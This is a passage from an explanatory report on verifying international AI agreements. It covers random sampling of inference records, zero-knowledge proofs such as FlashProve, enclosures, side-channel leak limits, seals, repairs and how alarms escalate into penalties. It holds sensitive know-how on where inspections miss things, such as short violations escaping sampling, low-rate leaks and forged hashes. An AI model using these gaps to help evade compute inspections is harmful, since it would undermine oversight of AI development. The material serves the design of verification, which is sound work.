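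The privacy of other customers depends on whether the content of their requests affects the rounding. In Cankaya's tests, only the number of requests in the batch mattered, so the host could keep the other requests out of the auditing environment. But *Signed but Steerable* (2026) found a different result in smaller models that turn text into lists of numbers. With one common compressed format, results changed by up to 0.03 depending on the other inputs, because the format adjusts its scale to the whole batch. An exact replay would then need the whole batch. *Exact Embedding Verification on an Edge NPU* (2026), however, reports that a small commercial AI chip returned identical results for every batch size. The choice of hardware and number format therefore affects how easy a system is to inspect.

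### How many records does the inspector have to check?

Nobody could replay everything a large cluster does, so the inspector relies on random samples. If a fraction p of the records is false, the chance that n checks find at least one false record is, as for any random challenge,

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The table shows the figures Cankaya calculates from this formula. The last column gives the largest share of records that could be false, at 95 per cent confidence, if every check passes.

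| Records checked | Chance of detection if 1% are false | Chance of detection if 0.1% are false | Largest plausible false share after a clean result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% | 2.95% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% | 0.99% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 63% | 0.30% |
| 3,000 | about 100% | 95% | 0.10% |
| 10,000 | about 100% | over 99.9% | 0.03% |

For small p, (1 − p)ⁿ is close to e^(−pn), which falls to 5 per cent when pn is about 3. The inspector therefore needs about 3/p checks for a 95 per cent chance of detection. That is 300 checks for a false share of 1 per cent and 3,000 for 0.1 per cent.

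A small share of a large cluster's work can still be many requests. Cankaya estimates that 200,000 GPUs would answer about 17 billion requests a day. If one in a million were false, 3,000 random checks that day would almost certainly miss all 17,000. If the host and the daily checks both continued for a year, the chance of detection would rise to about 67 per cent. Random checks are therefore much better at catching a lasting programme than a short violation.

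The formula also assumes that checking a false record always detects it. If checks detect only half of the false records they examine, the inspector needs about twice as many checks. Exact replay comes closest to detecting every false record. Replay with a tolerance, and especially an AI agent's judgement about content, may miss many of them.

The computing power needed is modest. In the bit-exact paper, Cankaya considers 3,200 requests of about 6,000 tokens each, for a model that uses 100 billion weights per token. Three server processors could do the basic arithmetic in a day, or about 30 if imitating a GPU's rounding makes the work ten times as slow. Ten times as many requests, each with 100,000 tokens, would need 275 processors without that slowdown and probably several thousand with it. That is still small next to the cluster under inspection, but it would no longer fit into a few racks.

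### Proofs that need no shared room

In plan B, none of the host's readable data enter a machine that the inspector controls. The host runs the model, then computes a zero-knowledge proof that the declared model produced the output. Formally, the host proves that it knows some secret w for which

C(x, w) = y

Here C is a public computation, such as running a model with a certain structure. The values x and y are public, and w contains everything the host wants to hide, such as the weights and the intermediate results. The inspector checks the proof on its own computer at home and learns nothing about w beyond what x and y already imply.

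Until recently this was too slow for large models. zkLLM, a system from 2024, took 803 seconds on one A100 GPU to prove a single pass over 2,048 tokens for a model with 13 billion weights, which is about 108 proofs a day. That speed would still be enough for random checks if the host set aside enough GPUs. Cankaya calculates that 100 GPUs out of 200,000 could produce about 11,000 such proofs a day, and that if every check passed, this would rule out more than 0.028 per cent of the records being false.

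In November 2026 Anthropic's security researchers released FlashProve, a much faster system they built with colleagues from several universities and companies. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) focuses mainly on ordinary users, who cannot tell whether the model they pay for is the one that answers. It adds that such proofs could help verify compliance with requirements on the pace of AI development.

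In *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, Pogorelec (2026) gives figures for FlashProve's three stages. First, the provider commits to the weights, which takes about 39 minutes and covers roughly 16 million requests. The provider then computes a proof for each answer, at about 110 tokens a second on one H100 chip. Finally, the user checks the proof. For a request of 1,024 tokens, the proof is about 19 megabytes and the check takes 17 seconds on 24 processor threads, or 21 seconds on one.

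The team tested the system on Llama 4 Maverick, a mixture-of-experts model with 400 billion weights, about 17 billion of which are active for each token. A proof took about 72 times as much GPU time as ordinary inference, and about 94 times at the heaviest load. Gloria Z's description of such proofs as several orders of magnitude slower is no longer accurate, at least for a model of this kind.

An inspector needs the host to prove only a sample of its answers. Proving every answer would be prohibitive with an overhead of 70 to 95 times. At 110 tokens a second, one H100 could prove 3,000 requests of 1,024 tokens in just under eight hours. With zkLLM, proving 3,000 passes of 2,048 tokens through a smaller model would have taken an A100 about four weeks.

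### What a proof of inference leaves open

The team proved FlashProve's main security properties in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a mathematical proof. These properties are that honest proofs pass, false ones fail, and a proof reveals nothing beyond the truth of the claim. One of the two checking programs is also written in Lean, and it gave the same result as the other, faster program on every test.

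The system exists as a paper, a Lean protocol and running code. Anthropic doesn't promise that the three match, so people have to compare them by hand. No formal check covers the host's program, which produces the proofs. This is probably a bigger worry for the host than for the inspector, because a faulty proof should fail the inspector's check, but a fault in the program might put secret information into a proof that passes.

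Cankaya's plan to use such proofs on tapped traffic has two further problems. First, zero-knowledge proofs work with whole numbers, whereas GPUs round in the complicated ways described above. To match a recorded answer exactly, the proof would have to reproduce the GPU's rounding, and nobody has worked out how to do that efficiently. A check with a tolerance, like Token-DiFR, might be enough, but some hidden capacity would remain. Second, most proof systems require the model's structure to be public, and developers often keep it secret. Researchers have hidden the structure only for simpler models that process images.

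A proof of inference also does not show what the inference was for, so the host would have to prove separately that agreed screening software had checked the text and passed it. If that software is a large AI model, this requires at least one more computationally intensive proof, and the software can still misclassify the text.

### What does each side have to trust?

*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* combines these methods in one proposal. All traffic from the host's computers passes through the inspector's device, which records commitments to it in encrypted form. The inspector then challenges the host to show that a randomly chosen output is close to what permitted work on the recorded inputs would have produced. The better the permitted work predicts each token, the less room the output has for results from undeclared work. The inspector only has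 to limit how much of the output is unexplained, without having to find the hidden work.

The proposal, so far a design with a plan for a prototype, allows three ways to repeat the computation. The host can repeat it in an enclosure that the inspector controls, the inspector can repeat it in an enclosure that the host controls, or the host can supply a zero-knowledge proof. The table compares these options with Cankaya's three clusters. Its entries are inferences from the designs, since nobody has tested any of these designs between rivals.

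| Method | What the host has to trust | What the inspector has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Three clusters that compare verdicts | The room is sealed, and its own cluster will notice any extra output | Its own cluster works, and the host cannot interfere with it |
| Host's computer in the inspector's enclosure | The enclosure does not record or leak its data | The enclosure cuts the host's computer off from outside help |
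| Inspector's computer in the host's enclosure | The enclosure lets out only the verdict | The host has not tampered with the computer or the verdict |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Its own proving software leaks nothing | The mathematics and its own checking software |

The proof requires the least trust, because each side relies only on public mathematics and software it can run on its own computers. It also removes the need for a room where a few leaked bits could do serious harm. Cankaya treats proofs as the second choice because they take so much computation, but his figures come from zkLLM. FlashProve considerably weakens that objection for proofs of which model produced an answer.

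For questions about content, the auditing environment remains more practical because it can run new screening software as soon as the parties agree on it, without first turning that software into a provable computation.

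## What must be guarded, and what happens after an alarm?

A replay or a proof can cover only traffic that the taps recorded. If the host can communicate with its chips another way, it can get results out without leaving a hash for anyone to challenge. Cankaya and colleagues acknowledge that their whole design depends on the tapped links being the only way out of the building, and leave the physical monitoring to others.

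The inspector has to stop the data centre's owner from secretly communicating with its own machines, in a building that the owner runs. Secure buildings are usually meant to protect the owner's secrets from outsiders. Cankaya and colleagues compare the inspector's problem to an insider threat, because the people to watch are authorised to be there.

Arms control offers a partial precedent. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) describes how thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk for thirteen years and watched every truck that left the gate. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. But missiles have to be moved by truck, while the result of a computation can fit on a memory card.

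### What to watch, what to sample and what never to trust

Cankaya's reference design of June 2026 sorts the equipment and people in a data centre into three groups.

| Watched all the time | Inspected at random | Never trusted, even after inspection |
|---|---|---|
| People who enter or leave, and the devices they touch | Optical parts that control where data can go | Chips that the party relying on them did not make and assemble at home |
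| Cables of the taps and sensors | Sensors that listen for stray signals | Software from elsewhere, unless engineers can verify it mathematically |
| The area around the building | Seals | |
| Stray radio and sound from the servers | Who made each device | |

People and cables need constant watching because a few unsupervised minutes may be enough to change something. Optical parts are harder to change, and both sides can understand what is inside them. No inspection is enough for a chip, so guards only have to confirm that the right device is in the right place with the right cables attached.

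The inspector owns the sensors for stray signals, but they are allowed to send the inspector only an alarm. Both sides check that the sensors work as specified.

Cankaya bases these rules on his own research and conversations with security experts, and he asks readers for corrections. He also calls his account of the possible threats under-developed.

### Why accept a small leak?

All electronic equipment gives off some stray signals. *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), from Cankaya's institute, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), surveys ways to limit signals through air, solid objects, cooling water and power lines, as well as data that people carry out by hand. MIRI concludes that allowing leaks of up to a few kilobits per second would make the defences much cheaper and simpler than allowing none.

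At that rate, copying a large model would take years, though a short answer could still get out. The rate is also too low for the usual way of training a model across several groups of chips, because the groups have to exchange large amounts of data.

The survey uses a standard result from information theory, the Shannon–Hartley theorem, to calculate how weak a hidden signal has to be:

C = B × log₂(1 + S/N)

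Here C is the highest possible data rate, B the width of the frequency band, S the signal strength and N the noise strength. To keep a band one gigahertz wide below one kilobit per second, the signal must be about 1.4 million times weaker than the noise. The inspector can weaken the signal with metal enclosures and filters, and raise the noise with transmitters. Sensors monitor for signals that should not be there, and inspectors search for hidden equipment. These defences support each other, since a signal strong enough to overcome the noise is easier for a sensor to detect.

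MIRI estimates that the parts would cost between $35,000 and $150,000 for a group of eight server racks, or about 0.1 to 0.5 per cent of the price of the racks. The estimate excludes the cost of guards and inspections.

The estimate comes from three weeks of research, and nobody has tested the complete set-up. Three parts in particular need more work:

- Filters for power lines exist, but manufacturers build them mostly by hand and to order, so the cost of mass production is uncertain.
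- The combination of noise and listening still needs a hardware demonstration for the different types of signal.
- Existing enclosures for secret work are unsuitable for deployment on a large scale. Enclosures for AI racks also need openings for air, power and cables, which make them harder to shield.

The survey suggests keeping the exact sensitivity of some sensors secret, so that the host can't be sure what they will miss. This may deter cheating, but it conflicts with the rule from warhead inspections that neither side accepts a "black box" from the other. A host that doesn't know what a sensor can pick up will find it hard to certify that the sensor isn't being used to spy.

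Inspectors could also take some racks apart completely. At the survey's price of $4 million a rack, destroying ten this way would cost $40 million each time. If one rack in a hundred contained hidden equipment, a random sample of ten would include one only about 10 per cent of the time. The survey also leaves open whether a skilled state could hide equipment that even a teardown would miss. Teardowns therefore seem more useful as an occasional threat than as a routine check.

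### What can seals, enclosures and guards establish?

A seal can show that somebody has opened or moved something since the inspector applied it, but it can't prevent them from doing so. It works only if the inspector comes back to check it and can recognise a copy. MIRI suggests casting some of the inspector's electronics in clear resin with reflective particles and recording the pattern, much as the British inspectors did with glitter. The pattern would reveal tampering after manufacture but not during it.

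A tamper-evident enclosure does the same job for a whole device. Petrie and Aarne consider such enclosures sufficient for verification if nobody could tamper with many devices unnoticed. That standard suits AI chips, because large-scale secret training needs many of them, but it is too weak for network taps, since a single altered tap might hide the traffic of a few hundred chips.

Guards and cameras can catch an action as it happens, even if it leaves no trace, and guards can also intervene. But people can be bribed or threatened. Cankaya therefore suggests that the host could insist on inspection teams whose members have diverse backgrounds and watch each other. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* points out that hosts already run the risk that their own staff will be bribed.

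The inspector would supply most of the seals, sensors and enclosures around the host's servers, because the inspector relies on them. The host would supply escorts, who would stay with the inspectors throughout, as in nuclear inspections. For the small clusters that examine secret records, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes two layers of security. The inspector would provide and guard the machines, while the host would control the surrounding room, block wireless signals and check what the operators take out of the room.

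Physical access can partly make up for immature technology. Scher and Thiergart write that inspectors could start visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras immediately, whereas most of the other methods they reviewed need years of research. But the host has to admit a rival's inspectors to its most sensitive buildings.

### Installation, power and repairs

After a tap has passed every laboratory test, both sides still need to watch it being transported to the data centre and installed. Cankaya lists secure installation as an open question for both the taps and the auditing environment. He adds that a complete design would have to protect the equipment at every stage of its life, which he does not yet attempt.

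He also leaves open how to power the monitors. The host would normally supply the electricity and could therefore switch the monitors off. The inspector would notice if the hashes stopped, so a cheating host would have to replace them with convincing forgeries. But a genuine power cut would also stop the hashes, and the inspector would have to find out the cause. A separate power supply would be one more device to certify and authenticate.

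Repairs are probably the hardest part because they never end. By the estimate of Cankaya and colleagues, a cluster of 200,000 GPUs has about 96 hardware failures a day. MIRI's groups of eight racks contain 576 GPUs each, so the cluster would have about 347 of them. If every failure required a technician, somebody would have to open each group's enclosure on average every

347 / 96 ≈ 3.6 days

Many failures need only a restart, so the real interval between repairs should be longer. Even so, inspectors would have to supervise technicians and replace seals every day. With smaller enclosures, each repair would expose fewer chips, but the cluster would need more enclosures.

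### What does an alarm mean?

When a replay does not reproduce the recorded answer, the cause may be cheating, a software fault or a random hardware error. If the alarm comes from software that classifies conversations by purpose, the software may have misclassified the conversation.

Random hardware errors are probably the least common of these causes. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* cites two studies, one that found up to one random memory error per billion device-hours and another that found up to thirty. If each of 200,000 AI chips counts as one device, the higher figure means about one error a week across the cluster. The real number could be higher because each server contains many memory chips. Even so, random checks would rarely select an affected record. Repeating the check corrects an error in the replay but not one in the original computation, because the hash was made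 from the wrong result.

Mistakes by the screening software are a bigger worry. The share of alarms that are real is

pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

Here p is the share of records that break the rules, d the chance that a check detects such a record, and f the chance that a check wrongly flags a compliant one. As an invented example, suppose one record in 10,000 breaks the rules, the check always detects it, and it wrongly flags one compliant record in 1,000. With 3,000 checks a day, the inspector would get about three false alarms a day and one real alarm about every three days, so only about one alarm in eleven would be real.

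At that rate, an inspector who treated every alarm as a violation would accuse an honest host several times a day. Cankaya cites the overconfident claims about weapons of mass destruction in Iraq as a warning against escalating on ambiguous technical evidence. An inspector who has investigated a hundred false alarms may also start to dismiss later alarms, which would help a host that cheats only occasionally.

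Plausible excuses weaken deterrence too, because a host may escape the penalty even after detection. If q is the chance that an investigation ends in a finding of cheating, the host stays honest only if

d × q × loss > gain

If the chance of detection is 50 per cent and every investigation reaches a finding, the loss has to be more than twice the gain to deter cheating. If only one investigation in five reaches a finding, the loss has to be more than ten times the gain. Better investigation can therefore deter cheating as much as better detection does.

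### How many faults should the parties tolerate?

A device can leak one bit to the inspector through a deliberate fault that looks like any other failure. The device fails for one answer to a yes-or-no question and works normally for the other, so the inspector learns the answer.

Cankaya gives no number for the agreed limit on faults, but an example shows the trade-off. Suppose an honest device averages four random faults a month.

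| Monthly limit | How often an honest device exceeds it | Room for deliberate faults in an average month |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | About once in nine months | 2 |
| 10 | About once in 29 years | 6 |

The higher limit avoids almost all needless investigations, but at one bit per fault it could leak about 72 bits a year. That would be too little to help a host smuggle out a model, but it might be too much for the auditing environment, where even a few bits can matter. The parties also must know the honest fault rate before choosing a limit. Cankaya wants tests before deployment to find the typical causes of false alarms.

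Cankaya and colleagues suggest that the warden could add fake failures to the host's outgoing traffic. These would look the same from outside as the host's own failures, so an observer could not tell which ones the host had chosen. Because some users would receive broken answers, the parties would probably do this only if the ordinary limit was not strict enough.

### From a question to a penalty

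Cankaya wants the parties to agree on a procedure that gradually discloses more information until they can attribute an alarm to either error or malice. He does not specify one. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* comes closest, with five increasingly serious responses to ambiguous evidence:

1. The inspector asks the host for an explanation.
2. The inspector investigates the suspicious site or activity more closely, for example by checking more samples.
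3. The parties allow more intrusive checks. The tests may release more information, and more people may examine the host's records, starting with the host's own staff and ending, if necessary, with the inspector reading the host's code.
4. In extreme cases, the inspector demands that the host switch off some or all of its AI clusters during the investigation.
5. The parties impose part of a penalty, or impose a penalty with some probability, without waiting for conclusive proof.

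The first two steps have precedents in arms control. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* quotes a 1985 study by Krass, who considered a permanent commission of experts perhaps the most important form of cooperation between treaty parties. Such a commission gives the parties a regular place to discuss misunderstandings and minor technical violations before they lead to accusations. It does not determine who is right if the experts still disagree.

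The precedent for the second step is the IAEA's practice of taking a new inventory of all the nuclear material at a facility after some ambiguous findings. This is slow and expensive, but the material can still be measured, so the inventory can show whether any is missing. A computation leaves only records, so the nearest equivalent would be to challenge many more hashes from the same period. If the mismatches all involve one software version, a fault is more likely, though a clever host might imitate that pattern.

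Neither precedent shows how to prove intent. Sometimes the parties can avoid the question by making cooperation an obligation. In nuclear non-proliferation, inspectors can presume that a state has something to hide if it refuses to cooperate. An AI agreement could likewise define refusal as a violation. A host that can't produce the data behind a hash would then have broken the rules, whatever its reasons. This doesn't help when a host cooperates fully and blames the software.

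If an alarm leads to more intrusive checks, an inspector who wants the host's secrets has a reason to raise one. Even a few kilobytes of additional output could reveal an algorithm or some users' data. Switching off a cluster stops any violation there but may cost an honest host a great deal. Partial penalties discourage a host from committing many small, ambiguous violations, but they also punish honest hosts for bad luck.

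Someone also has to be willing to request an inspection. Andersson Sundén and colleagues studied 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties and warn that states tend not to request special "challenge" inspections when the suspected violator has a powerful protector. They propose that unusual computing activity should trigger an inspection automatically, so that no government has to make an accusation. This would also be less insulting to an honest host. But if only one alarm in eleven is real, most of these inspections would find no violation. The parties would also still have to agree on how unusual the activity must be to trigger one.
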